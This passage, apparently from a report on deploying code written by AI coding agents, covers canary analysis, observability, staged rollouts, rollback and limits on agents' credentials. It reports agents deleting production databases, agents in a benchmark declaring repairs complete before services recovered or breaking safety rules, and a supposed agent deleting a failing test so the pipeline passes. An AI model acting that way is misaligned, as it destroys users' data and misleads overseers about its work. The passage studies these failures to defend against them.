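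Severe incidents are the hardest to study because they are rare. Suppose engineers' changes fail 2% of the time and agents' changes 4%. By a standard rule of thumb, a company would need about 1,100 changes from each to detect the difference reliably. If the failures were severe incidents, caused by one in 10,000 engineers' changes and two in 10,000 agents' changes, the company would need about 235,000 changes from each. Spotify, with its 4,500 deployments a day, could collect that many in just over 100 days if agents made half of them. A team that deploys 100 times a month would need almost 400 years. Only the largest companies, or many smaller ones sharing their records, could learn whether agents cause more severe incidents.

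Randomly assigning each change to an agent or an engineer would rule out most of the other explanations, but developers may not accept it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. When METR tried to repeat it in 2026, too many developers refused to work without AI, even for pay, according to Meiss. A company could more easily randomise how much review agents' low-risk changes receive, and see whether those with less review cause more incidents.

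## Detecting a bad release through observability

The harm from each faulty change an agent produces depends partly on how soon the team notices it. To notice it, the team needs records of what happened to customers' requests and a way to tell whether the new or old version handled each one.

### One failed checkout

Suppose the small online shop has released version 412 of its checkout to 5% of customers. This version contains the express-delivery option behind a feature flag, which is on for some of those customers. One customer chooses express delivery, presses the payment button, waits ten seconds and gets an error page. Each kind of telemetry records a different part of this failure.

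- **Metrics** are numbers that a system measures repeatedly, such as the share of checkouts that fail each minute. This customer adds one to the count of failures. Metrics are cheap to store and good for raising an alarm, but they don't show what happened to any one customer.
- **Logs** are timestamped messages about single events. The delivery service writes that at 14:03:17 it gave up waiting for the courier's price for order 48213. But each service keeps its own log, and none of them covers the whole order.
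- **Traces** follow one request through every service it touches. The checkout gives the request an ID, and each service attaches that ID to a timed record of its own work, called a span.

The trace of the failed order has three spans:

| Service | Work | Started after | Took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Handle the whole order | 0 s | 10.1 s | Error page |
| Basket | Look up the items | 0.01 s | 0.02 s | Success |
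| Delivery | Ask the courier for an express price | 0.05 s | 10.0 s | No answer |

There is no payment span, which suggests that the shop never charged the customer. The trace shows where the order failed, but not whether the release is to blame. To find that out, an engineer has to compare many orders, and every record has to carry the version and the state of the flag. Suppose 0.1% of checkouts normally fail, and the next 100,000 look like this:

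| Version | Express delivery | Checkouts | Failed | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | Not available | 95,000 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 412 | Off | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 412 | On | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| All | | 100,000 | 199 | 0.2% |

Without labels, the engineer sees only the last row, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% that could be a temporary problem at the bank. With the version label, she sees that 2.1% of version 412's checkouts fail. With the flag label as well, she sees that express delivery fails one time in ten and that turning it off will probably stop the failures. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives a similar example, in which a fault that breaks 20% of requests in a 5% canary raises the overall error rate to 1%.

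Knowing the version narrows the search only to one deployment. Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes a normal day of about 70 pull requests in 12 to 14 deployments, or five to six pull requests per version. Honeycomb recommends that spans also identify the pull request and the agent session that produced the code. An engineer can then look up how an earlier change is behaving in production now, even if nobody on the team wrote it.

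### Comparing two versions

In a canary release, the old and new versions run at the same time. Google warns that comparing the service before and after a release is riskier, because a Monday release would be measured against weekend traffic.

Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe the system that Google used to check hundreds of thousands of production changes a day:

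1. A rollout tool installs the change on some servers, the canary, and picks others that still run the old version as the control.
2. The analysis service collects the same metrics from both groups, normally for at least five minutes.
3. For each metric, a statistical test determines whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control.
4. If any test fails, the whole evaluation fails, and the rollout tool can stop the release or alert a person.

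CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, sets up its control more carefully. It starts new servers for both the old and new versions of the code, according to Dauginis and Chen in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*. A server that has just started uses memory differently from one that has run for days, so comparing a new canary with long-running servers would mix the effect of the restart with the effect of the code.

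This system blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, 82% more than in the previous quarter, although the number of canary releases grew by only 28%. Dauginis and Chen attribute the increase to better checks, and say they had not yet seen AI-written code lower quality. They say many of the blocked releases could have harmed customers, but not how many would have. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimated canary releases could prevent a quarter of all its incidents. Both figures depend on the companies' own judgement of what would have happened otherwise.

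Comparing the canary with the old version can miss some failures. If the new version overloads a database that both versions use, both get slower and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore also recommends fixed limits, such as a maximum error rate for the whole service. CloudKitchens had outages in which the canary looked healthier than the old version, because the release had changed the format of some data and only the new code could read it. The company now also uses traces to check whether orders still go through from start to finish.

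### How long a comparison takes

Suppose a fault raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The team wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fault, and tests at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of an alarm when the two versions are equally good. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500.

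A service with 100 requests a second sends five of them to a 5% canary, so it needs about 80 minutes. A service with one request a second needs more than five days. Larger faults show much sooner:

| Error rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests per group | Time at 100 requests a second | Time at 1 request a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 78 minutes | 5.4 days |
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 10 minutes | 16 hours |
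| 5% | 160 | 32 seconds | 53 minutes |

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* similarly describes a canary as large enough to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but too small to reveal subtle effects, which a team can measure once more users have the change. The times in the table also apply only if the fault appears at a steady rate. If a fault appears only under heavy traffic, a canary won't reveal it while traffic is light, however long it runs.

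The small service takes longer to collect its 23,500 canary requests, but the fault also causes failures more slowly there, so either service has had about 24 extra failures by the time it reaches that number. The small service could send half its traffic to the new version and finish in 13 hours, with the same 24 extra failures. But if the new version had a worse fault that broke every checkout, a canary with half the traffic would affect ten times as many customers as a 5% canary before anyone could react.

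### False alarms

Now suppose the shop watches 20 metrics and tests each at the 5% level. If the metrics are independent and the new version is perfectly sound, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The true figure is usually lower because real metrics are rarely independent. A slow database, for example, raises both delays and errors. The figure can still be high enough that engineers stop believing the alarms, as happened at OANDA before its costly failure. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen metrics, but even 12 independent ones would give a 46% chance of a false alarm. The shop could instead test each of its 20 metrics at the 0.25% level, which would bring the overall chance back to about 5%. It would then need about 45,000 requests in each group, which would take two and a half hours to collect instead of 78 minutes.

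Engineers also cause false alarms by checking too often. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix repeated tests designed for a single use because they wanted to catch faults early. If a team tests one metric ten times at equal intervals as the data comes in, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Netflix moved to sequential tests, which keep that chance at the chosen level however often someone checks. A developer can then stop a very bad release within moments without increasing the chance of false alarms on good ones.

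Lindon and colleagues also object to comparing averages. Suppose every checkout takes one second in the old version. In the new one, 99% take 0.9 seconds and 1% take 10.9 seconds. The average is still one second, but one customer in a hundred now waits long enough to give up. Netflix's tests therefore compare the whole distribution of times.

CloudKitchens at first rolled back a release whenever any check failed, and unreliable metrics caused many unnecessary rollbacks. Now only proven checks trigger a rollback. Newer checks alert an engineer, who decides whether the problem is real, and experimental checks only collect data.

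Google tried to reduce false alarms by having its system learn how each service normally behaves during a release. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if someone keeps retrying a dangerous release, the system eventually classifies the dangerous behaviour as normal. A coding agent told to retry until the release passes could plausibly cause this much faster than a person.

### When releases overlap

Google strongly advises running one canary at a time. Canaries for the busier service in the table take 78 minutes each, so six fit into an eight-hour day. If agents increase the service's output from five changes a day to 15, each canary can last only 32 minutes, which is long enough to reliably detect a rise to almost 0.3% but not one to 0.2%. The team can instead put several changes into each canary, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find, or run canaries at the same time.

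When releases overlap, one customer can receive several changes, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure. Suppose version 413 goes to 5% of customers while a flag turns on a new payment page for a random half of all customers. Each change works alone, but checkouts fail 20% of the time when a customer has both. The team responsible for version 413 sees about 10% of its checkouts fail, while the payment team sees about 1% fail, and either could reasonably suspect the other's change. Records labeled with both the version and the flag setting show that the failures come from the 2.5% of customers who have both changes. That group is half the size of the original canary, so collecting the same number of requests takes twice as long.

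In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) used three test applications to measure how often an alert was compatible with more than one active fault. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, so that around six were active at any time. The proportions of such alerts were 39%, 76% and 47%. The researchers made the test crowded on purpose, and few real services have six faults at once, but the results show how quickly alerts become less useful for diagnosis when faults overlap.

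### Faults that surface late

Some releases do harm that the team's metrics don't register at all. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic explained why users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had complained for weeks that its work was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In production | Intended benefit | What users noticed |
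|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Shorter waits | Less intelligent answers |
| Clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March – 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| An instruction to write shorter responses | 16–20 April | Less wordy output | Worse code |

The lower reasoning effort worked as Anthropic intended. In Anthropic's tests, it had made the model slightly less intelligent and the waits much shorter. But Anthropic was mistaken about what users wanted, because they preferred the more intelligent model even with longer waits.

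The second change had a bug. Claude Code should have cleared the old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it kept clearing it at every later turn. The agent continued working without its reasoning for earlier decisions. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Opus 4.7, a newer model, found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty pull requests and the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Better automated review might therefore have caught the bug before release.

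Anthropic released the instruction about length after several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. One test in a broader set run afterwards showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction immediately.

Ordinary error metrics would have missed all three, because a request that produces poor code still finishes without an error. The changes also reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like broad, inconsistent decline. The bug in the second change did have a measurable effect, because each affected request also failed to reuse stored work. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast. Comparing that reuse between the old and new versions, only in sessions that had been idle, might have exposed the bug within days, but someone would have had to think of making that comparison. Majors complains that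 tests only confirm what their authors thought to check, and the same applies to metrics.

Users' complaints led Anthropic to the faults, but complaints are a slow way to detect a bad release. Many users at first assumed they were doing something wrong, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). Anthropic began investigating reports in early March and found them hard to distinguish from the usual mix of feedback.

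Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. The company opened an investigation only late that month and found three separate infrastructure bugs. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy practices also made the reports harder to investigate. A company that let its engineers read every conversation would find such faults sooner, but many customers would not accept the loss of privacy.

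After the 2026 episode, Anthropic promised longer trial periods and more gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence. These will help only if it measures quality during those periods. As paddo points out, showing a change to 5% of users for six hours does not detect a problem that surfaces in complaints three weeks later.

### Agents that read telemetry

Agents have also begun to help investigate alarms. One team at Amazon uses Kiro, the coding agent from the December 2025 interruption, to investigate problems in the service that runs Kiro itself. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses from one AI model were stalling halfway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had ruled out competing explanations and recommended a next step, so the engineer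 on call only had to read the result and decide what to do.

That speed is typical of the agent, which carries out about 250 investigations in a representative month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. In another case, it used request IDs to match each error with the part of the service that had handled it, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. A problem with those two groups' quotas had looked like a shortage of capacity for the whole model. An engineer could have found this too, but probably not while searching dozens of accounts on a weekend night.

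The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its actions, and it has read-only access to the accounts it examines. Only people can close a ticket or change its severity, and a person must review any fix the agent drafts. Each claim in a diagnosis links to the query behind it, so the engineer can check it. The agent learns from engineers' corrections, which the team stores and gives to every later session, but Somarouthu writes that the software that collects them once accepted whatever text was waiting. The published figures measure the agent's speed but not its accuracy, and Amazon sells Kiro.

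Palcuie, an engineer on Anthropic's reliability team, gives a more mixed account in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk from March 2026. He calls AI models "superhuman" at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude traced the errors to requests with exactly 22 images, sent by about 200 accounts. It also found that someone had created roughly 4,000 similar accounts, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a software bug and left the accounts alone.

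Claude was much worse at working out causes. Anthropic's servers cache the work already done on each conversation, and have to redo it if they lose the cache. On Palcuie's graphs, requests then double just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded from these graphs that demand had grown and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note about the cache fixed this one mistake, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

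Two lines rising together on a graph don't show that one caused the other, whether a person or a model is reading it. Palcuie's team keeps a list of important changes, and Claude picks out those made shortly before the incident. Palcuie treats these as possible causes. Where a rollback is easy, he tries it and sees whether the errors fall, which is closer to an experiment. A canary gives better evidence because the old and new versions serve the same customers at the same time. This is a reason to collect the comparison before an incident rather than rely on an agent to reconstruct the cause afterwards.

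Later research has found similar errors. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model correctly identified file upload as the broken part but attributed the failure to a generic backend fault instead of the configuration change that caused it. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that an agent often skipped some available files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. A model can also reach the correct answer by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a large share of the correct diagnoses lacked proper support in the evidence, which makes Kiro's links to its queries valuable.

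*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could both diagnose and repair a live system. Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made a total of 3,000 attempts at 20 repair tasks in realistic applications. Twelve of the tasks involved several faults. The best configuration succeeded about 64% of the time. In the eight models with comparable reasoning settings, the success rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest.

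The agents often found the right repair but misjudged when it was finished. They carried out every step of the correct repair in 1,638 attempts, but 41% of these still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a backlog of jobs remained. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by changing a setting again after fixing it. On the tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the repair in 595 attempts and declared the repair complete in 549 of them.

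## Guardrails that limit and reverse the damage

An alarm helps customers only if the team can then stop the bad release or undo it. The expected disruption from one release, in customer-hours, is

chance of failure × customers affected × hours until recovery

Suppose a release to 100,000 customers has a 2% chance of failing, and a failure takes four hours to repair. The table adds one type of guardrail at a time.

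| Guardrail added | Chance of failure | Customers affected | Hours | Expected customer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 100,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| Better tests and review | 1% | 100,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Release to 5% of customers first | 1% | 5,000 | 4 | 200 |
| Automatic rollback | 1% | 5,000 | 0.2 | 10 |

Because these effects multiply, a team with all three could release many times as often and still cause less disruption than before. But the last two rows assume that the fault shows up while only 5% of customers have the release, which did not happen in the Azure outage of 29 October 2025.

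### Independent tests

LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026) gives an illustrative case of tests that share the code's mistake. An AI assistant adds an idempotency key, a unique token that stops a retried request from paying twice, to the header of each request a payment service sends. The outside payment provider accepts the key only in the body. The tests all pass because they use a mock, a stand-in for the provider built on the same wrong assumption, but payouts silently stop in production.

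Agents seem to use mocks more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or changed tests, compared with 13% of other commits, but that the agents' work also had proportionally more mocks (36% against 28%). A large number of new tests may therefore provide little evidence that the code works with other systems.

Mocks are still useful for rare cases, such as an unexpected error from another service. In a 2020 article reprinted in AWS (2021), the Amazon engineer Clare Liguori writes that Amazon's quick early tests use mocks, and later tests call the real services to check the assumptions built into the mocks. LeadDev recommends a similar check for every outside service, as well as mutation testing, in which a team puts small faults into the code to see whether the tests catch them. LeadDev says incidents typically fell by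 about a third within two quarters in teams that adopted its recommended controls, but it gives no data on those teams.

### Matching review to risk

Reviewers can't give every change the same attention when agents greatly increase the number of changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose 51% from a year earlier, while the share that reviewers reached within a day fell.

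Meta first developed its risk score for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when it held back changes. For a time, experts listed the risky parts of the code and Meta froze those, which blocked even harmless edits to comments there. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe the statistical model that replaced the lists. It uses about a dozen facts about each change, such as how many files it touches, how well the author knows the code and whether the code belongs to a critical service. The researchers tested the model on past changes:

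| Changes held back | Severe incidents caught | Compared with holding back changes at random |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 times as many |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 times as many |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 1.7 times as many |

A language model trained on past changes and their incidents did better. The 10% of changes it rated riskiest accounted for about 42% of severe incidents, so more than half still came from changes it rated safer.

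Amazon's Prime Video has a similar model. Its freezes block every change, although only about 5% of changes have caused incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that, on past data, 92.6% of the changes the model flagged had caused incidents (its precision), and that it flagged 78.8% of all the changes that had caused incidents (its recall). If it did equally well on 1,000 new changes, 50 of them dangerous, it would flag about 43 and let the other 957 through, including 11 of the dangerous ones. Prime Video had not yet tried the model during a live event. Adding the number of changed lines as an input made the predictions worse, so short changes are not necessarily safe.

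Meta now uses its score to decide which changes need a human reviewer at all. Its system, RADAR, works in four steps:

1. It checks whether this kind of change is eligible. An engineer's change to code that falls under financial-reporting law, for example, always goes to a person.
2. It compares the risk score with a limit. By default, an engineer's change must be among the safest 5% of all changes. A change from an AI tool must be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from an approved runbook, a stored prompt for one kind of task.
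3. A language model reads the change. It must place every part in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. Automated checks run before the change merges.

A runbook makes the same kind of change repeatedly, and it qualifies for the looser limit only if it has caused no production incidents in 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted its work. The looser limit therefore doesn't mean that Meta considers AI-written code safer in general. Meta also caps how many changes each runbook can merge in a day.

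RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it merged caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. But RADAR accepts only changes that look safe, so its incident rate would be lower even if its review added nothing. In the 2024 test, the half of changes scored as safer caused 15.4% of severe incidents and the riskier half caused 84.6%, so selecting by score alone produced a more than fivefold difference. To learn whether automated review is as good as human review, Meta would have to send some eligible changes to human reviewers at random and compare the results.

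The limits are also relative. If agents made every change at Meta twice as risky, half of the changes would still be among the safest 50%, so Meta would have to tighten the limit to keep the same level of risk.

### A staged rollout at Amazon

Some faults pass every test and review, and a staged rollout limits how many customers they reach. Liguori describes a typical rollout at AWS, which then had 24 regions, each divided into several zones. After review and testing, a new version goes through these stages:

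| Stage | Where the new version runs | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One server, with at most 10% of the requests in its zone or region | 1 hour |
| First wave | One quiet region, one zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Second wave | One busy region, one zone at a time | 2–4 hours |
| Third wave | Three regions | 2–4 hours |
| Fourth wave | Up to 12 regions | 2–4 hours |
| Fifth wave | The remaining regions | 2–4 hours |

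Every wave begins with its own one-box stage, then typically replaces at most a third of a region's servers at a time. The first region has little traffic, so that an obvious fault affects few customers, and the second has a lot, so that customers use as many parts of the new code as possible. The pipeline can also require a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests of a certain kind, before it continues.

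The whole rollout takes four or five business days, partly because of further waits between zones and partly because the pipeline starts deployments only when engineers are at work to deal with a failure. The next version enters the one-box stage as soon as the previous one has moved on, so a team can still deploy several times a day.

Other companies move faster. According to paddo, Vercel rolls out to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, spending six hours at each stage, and reaches everyone after a day. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports 180 deployments per workday in *The safety of speed* (2026). A merged change reaches customers in 12 minutes on average, and most servers receive it within six minutes of the deployment starting.

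Part of the difference is that nobody at Amazon normally watches a deployment, which is why Liguori calls the default waits conservative. Intercom expects the engineer who merged a change to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back. The two companies also offer different reliability. Intercom aims for availability above 99.8%, which would allow up to 17.5 hours of downtime a year, so Amazon's customers would probably not accept Intercom's approach for a storage service. Intercom says its speed makes it more stable, but it publishes no incident counts.

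### Feature flags and kill switches

A feature flag is a second way to limit how many customers a change reaches. The shop can deploy its express-delivery code to every server and turn it on for 1% of customers. If the feature fails, the shop can turn it off and keep everything else in the deployment, as AWS's *Implement change* recommends. Intercom's engineers can turn a flag off for everyone in under 60 seconds.

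A kill switch is a flag for emergencies, such as one that stops all express-delivery orders. paddo points out that engineers have to build it beforehand, because adding one during an outage requires the kind of deployment they are trying to avoid. The switch also has to work when other systems are broken. If the shop stores its flags in the same database that express delivery has overloaded, the servers may never receive the new setting.

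### What an agent's credentials allow

Staged rollouts and feature flags don't protect against an agent that acts directly on production, like the ones that deleted Lemkin's and Crane's databases. Instructing an agent never to touch production makes such a deletion less likely. If the agent's credential lacks permission to delete the database, the agent can't use that credential to delete it, even if it tries.

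AWS recommends giving every program its own identity, refusing any access that nobody has explicitly allowed, and regularly removing unused permissions. AWS wrote this advice in 2021 for people and ordinary programs, but it suits agents well. The shop's agent could have one credential for writing to its own branch and another for a test database of invented customers. Only the pipeline would hold the credential for deploying to production, and neither the pipeline nor the agent could delete the backups.

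Names such as "staging" can mislead. Intercom's pre-production servers receive no customer traffic, but they connect to its production databases, so an agent with full access to those servers could change real customers' data. To avoid a surprise like Crane's, a team can create a disposable database with the same settings and use the agent's credential to try to delete it.

### Agents that edit the pipeline

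An agent with limited credentials may still be able to edit the pipeline, which has broader credentials. For example, if a test fails because express delivery adds the wrong charge, the agent could remove that test from the pipeline's list, and the next run would pass.

Ghaleb compared agents' pull requests that changed the pipeline's configuration with those that didn't. Projects merged 67.8% of those that changed it and 71.8% of the others. Pipeline runs succeeded 75.6% of the time for those that changed it and 74.9% for the others. He concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code. The similar success rates are weak evidence for this, because a pull request that removes a failing test also counts as a success. Ghaleb accepts that merges and successful runs may not fully capture correctness.

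*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that between 43.1% and 56.2% of agents' pull requests that change both an application and its deployment infrastructure merged without human inspection. Project owners merging their own work doesn't fully explain this. Among outside contributors without special privileges, a pull request from an agent had 63.7% lower odds of human review than one from a person. If a person's pull request had an 80% chance of review, an agent's would have a chance of about 59%. These figures don't show how many of the unreviewed changes caused harm.

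A team can require a named engineer to approve any edit to the pipeline, and can run the checks defined on the main branch instead of the pull request's own version. Meta's RADAR similarly excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, including "test", so that no AI tool changes the testing system without a person's review.

### Automatic rollback

Automatic rollback shortens a failure because nobody has to wake up, find the cause and decide what to do. At Amazon, an alarm goes off when errors, delays or server load pass a limit. If any of a team's services in a region raises a serious alarm during a deployment, the system rolls back all of the team's ongoing deployments there, often before the engineer on call has started working on the problem. By design, this also rolls back some sound releases.

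Some teams keep the old version running on a second set of servers, so they can roll back just by sending traffic back to it. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends this method, known as blue/green deployment, for teams that want more control. Intercom's system returns to whatever version was running 20 minutes earlier. At 20 deployments an hour, this rollback also undoes about six other deployments, and it doesn't help if the fault was deployed more than 20 minutes ago.

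The limits that trigger a rollback are a matter of judgment. Slack's *The Scary Thing About Automating Deploys* explains that complex systems always produce some errors and that the normal level changes over time, so whether 100 errors is bad depends on the normal level at the time. Slack therefore introduced automatic rollback gradually. Slack's *Deploy Safety* says the company spent one quarter building the measurements and another rolling back by hand while checking that the alerts matched real harm to customers. Many of the automatic rollbacks that followed kept the effect on customers under ten minutes. Slack's targets were to detect a failure before 10% of servers had the change, and to repair it within ten minutes automatically or 20 by hand, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Slack — Deploy Safety* (2025).

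In its annual letter for 2022, the payments company Stripe (2023) reports that it deployed its core payments software 5,978 times, and that 1,100 of these deployments, or 18.4%, "failed to meet our acceptance criteria" and rolled back automatically. Stripe had already tested each change, running tests in parallel to finish within 15 minutes what would take a single processor 50 days. Reliability stayed above 99.999%, which means at most about five minutes of downtime a year.

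The count of 1,100 doesn't show how many rollbacks were false alarms, because very different situations could produce it. In both examples below, the checks catch 95% of faulty deployments:

| | Mostly real faults | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty deployments | 1,000 | 200 |
| Faulty deployments rolled back | 950 | 190 |
| Sound deployments rolled back | 150 | 910 |
| Total rollbacks | 1,100 | 1,100 |
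| Faulty deployments missed | 50 | 10 |

The checks prevent much harm in the first example but mostly waste engineers' time in the second. To find out which example applies, Stripe would have to investigate a sample of the rejected deployments, or redeploy some unchanged to see whether they fail again.

The figures also show a problem with DORA's change failure rate. If every rollback counted as a failure, Stripe's rate would be 18.4%, worse than the median respondent's 8–16%, even though its customers hardly noticed any failures. These figures predate coding agents. By the next annual letter, Stripe was deploying to one of its core services about 400 times a day, according to a1engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter*, though that number may cover more software than the 2022 count.

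### Changes that no rollback can undo

A rollback restores the old code but doesn't undo changes to the data. Suppose the shop stores delivery charges in euros, as 4.90, and wants to switch to cents, as 490. If an agent converts the column in one step, any server still running the old code will read 490 as euros and charge a customer €490 for delivery. A rollback would spread this error to every server.

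The safe way is to make the change in four steps:

| Step | What the team does | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Creates an empty column for cents, then deploys code that writes both columns but reads euros | The old code ignores the new column |
| Copy | Fills in cents for older orders in small batches and compares the two columns | Clear the new column and copy again |
| Switch | Deploys code that reads cents but still writes both columns | Return to the previous code, since the euro column is up to date |
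| Remove | Stops writing euros, waits, then deletes the euro column | Restore the column from a backup |

The order matters even within the first step. jaykoh.pages.dev (2026) describes how a developer made a new column required in the same deployment that began filling it in. The old version was still running and left the column empty, so the database rejected everything that version tried to save. The company lost 12 minutes of payment records. It now makes a column required only in a separate, later deployment.

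An agent can write the code for all four steps in minutes, but the team can't deploy them together because each new version has to reach every server before the next one starts. The three code deployments that the table lists before the final deletion would take about three weeks at Amazon's pace. At Intercom's, they could take less than an hour, plus the time for copying. But a team that hurries has less time to notice a mistake before it deletes the old column.

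Other changes leave the company's systems altogether:

- **Messages.** If faulty code emails 40,000 customers that their orders are cancelled, a rollback stops further emails but can't recall the ones already sent. The shop can send the first 100, wait for complaints and then send the rest.
- **Payments.** A refund is a new payment that corrects the old one, and paddo advises writing the code for it before anyone needs it. Rollback may not start at all, because some payment faults produce no errors. In an example from Stripe's developer blog, a business treats slow payment methods like cards, misses the confirmation that arrives a day or two later, and refunds money it has earned. Comparing the shop's records with the bank's every day would catch this sooner than an alarm on errors.
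- **Mobile apps.** A company can't remove a faulty version from its users' phones. It can only publish a new one and wait for people to install it. Teams therefore ship risky features turned off, and let the app ask a server whether to show them.
- **Cached content.** Copies of a wrong price can remain on other servers and in customers' browsers after the shop has corrected the original.

For code that only calculates something, Intercom can run the old and new versions side by side in production with a tool called Scientist, which compares the results and shows customers only the old version's result. The method would work for calculating a delivery fee but not for charging a card, because running both versions would charge the customer twice.

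### Configuration

A configuration change can break a service as badly as a code change can, and it often reaches every server faster. The Cloudflare and Azure outages both started with one. paddo adds a series of GitHub incidents in February 2026, almost all of which began with configuration changes, including one to a cache setting and one to permissions. He points out that the large outages also required a software defect that had been there for some time. The change that exposed the defect had bypassed the checks that code goes through.

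Amazon sends configuration and feature flags through separate pipelines, with the same staged rollout and automatic rollback as code. If a service can't read a new configuration file, for example, the rollback restores the old one. A team can also check the size and format of files that programs generate, like Cloudflare's list of features, before deploying them.

This seems to conflict with turning a flag off in 60 seconds. A team can resolve most of the conflict by turning features on gradually and off quickly, since turning a feature off usually returns customers to code that has already worked.

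In products that use a language model, prompts, model versions and tool definitions are also configuration. A change to any of them can affect how the product behaves for every customer, and paddo believes most teams release them without any of these controls.

### What the guardrails cost

Waiting delays a team's learning. A developer at Amazon may get the first results from real use within an hour, but a fault that affects only one distant region may take a week to appear. If agents help a team merge 15 changes a day and each takes five days to reach everyone, about 75 changes are rolling out at any time. Fixes normally wait too. Amazon lets urgent ones, such as security patches, go faster, but only after its most senior engineers have examined them, and it limits other changes in the meantime. Closing the pipeline at night and on Fridays also has a drawback, because changes pile up and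 then go out in larger batches.

Approvals can become routine. If an agent asks permission for 100 actions a day and one action a month is dangerous, the engineer approves about 2,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one and will probably stop reading them closely. Agents' code makes this worse, because a wrong change can look as tidy as a correct one. The monitoring company New Relic surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026, paddo reports. Of these, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at review, but 78% said it had led to more production incidents. A team can keep approvals meaningful by reserving them for the few actions that are irreversible or affect many customers, and relying on credentials and automatic checks for the rest.

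Old flags make software harder to understand and test. Intercom created more than 560 flags in three months and has to manage them actively to keep them from becoming permanent. Ten flags that can each be on or off give 1,024 possible combinations, far more than most teams test. Switched-off code can also stop working as the software around it changes. If the shop deletes its euro column while the old code still reads it, turning the flag off in an emergency will break the checkout. The shop can delete the flag and the old code once the new feature has worked for a few weeks, but it then loses the quickest way to turn the feature off.

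## Who learns when agents write the code

The case for deploying faster depends on someone learning about the code, the system or its users from each deployment. When agents write the code, find its faults and fix them, a team can deploy and get feedback from production many times without anyone learning much.

Suppose an engineer at the small Austrian online shop asks a coding agent to speed up the checkout and then goes home. The agent makes the checkout save each delivery price the courier quotes and reuse it for later orders to the same postcode. The pipeline deploys the change at 23:00. But the checkout now matches prices by postcode alone, without the country, and 1010 is a postcode in both Vienna and Auckland, so customers in Auckland start paying the price for Vienna. At 02:00 a second agent finds that the shop is losing money on orders to New Zealand and traces the loss to the change.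 A third agent adds the country, and the fix is live by 03:00.

| Possible learner | What has changed by morning | What learning would take |
|---|---|---|
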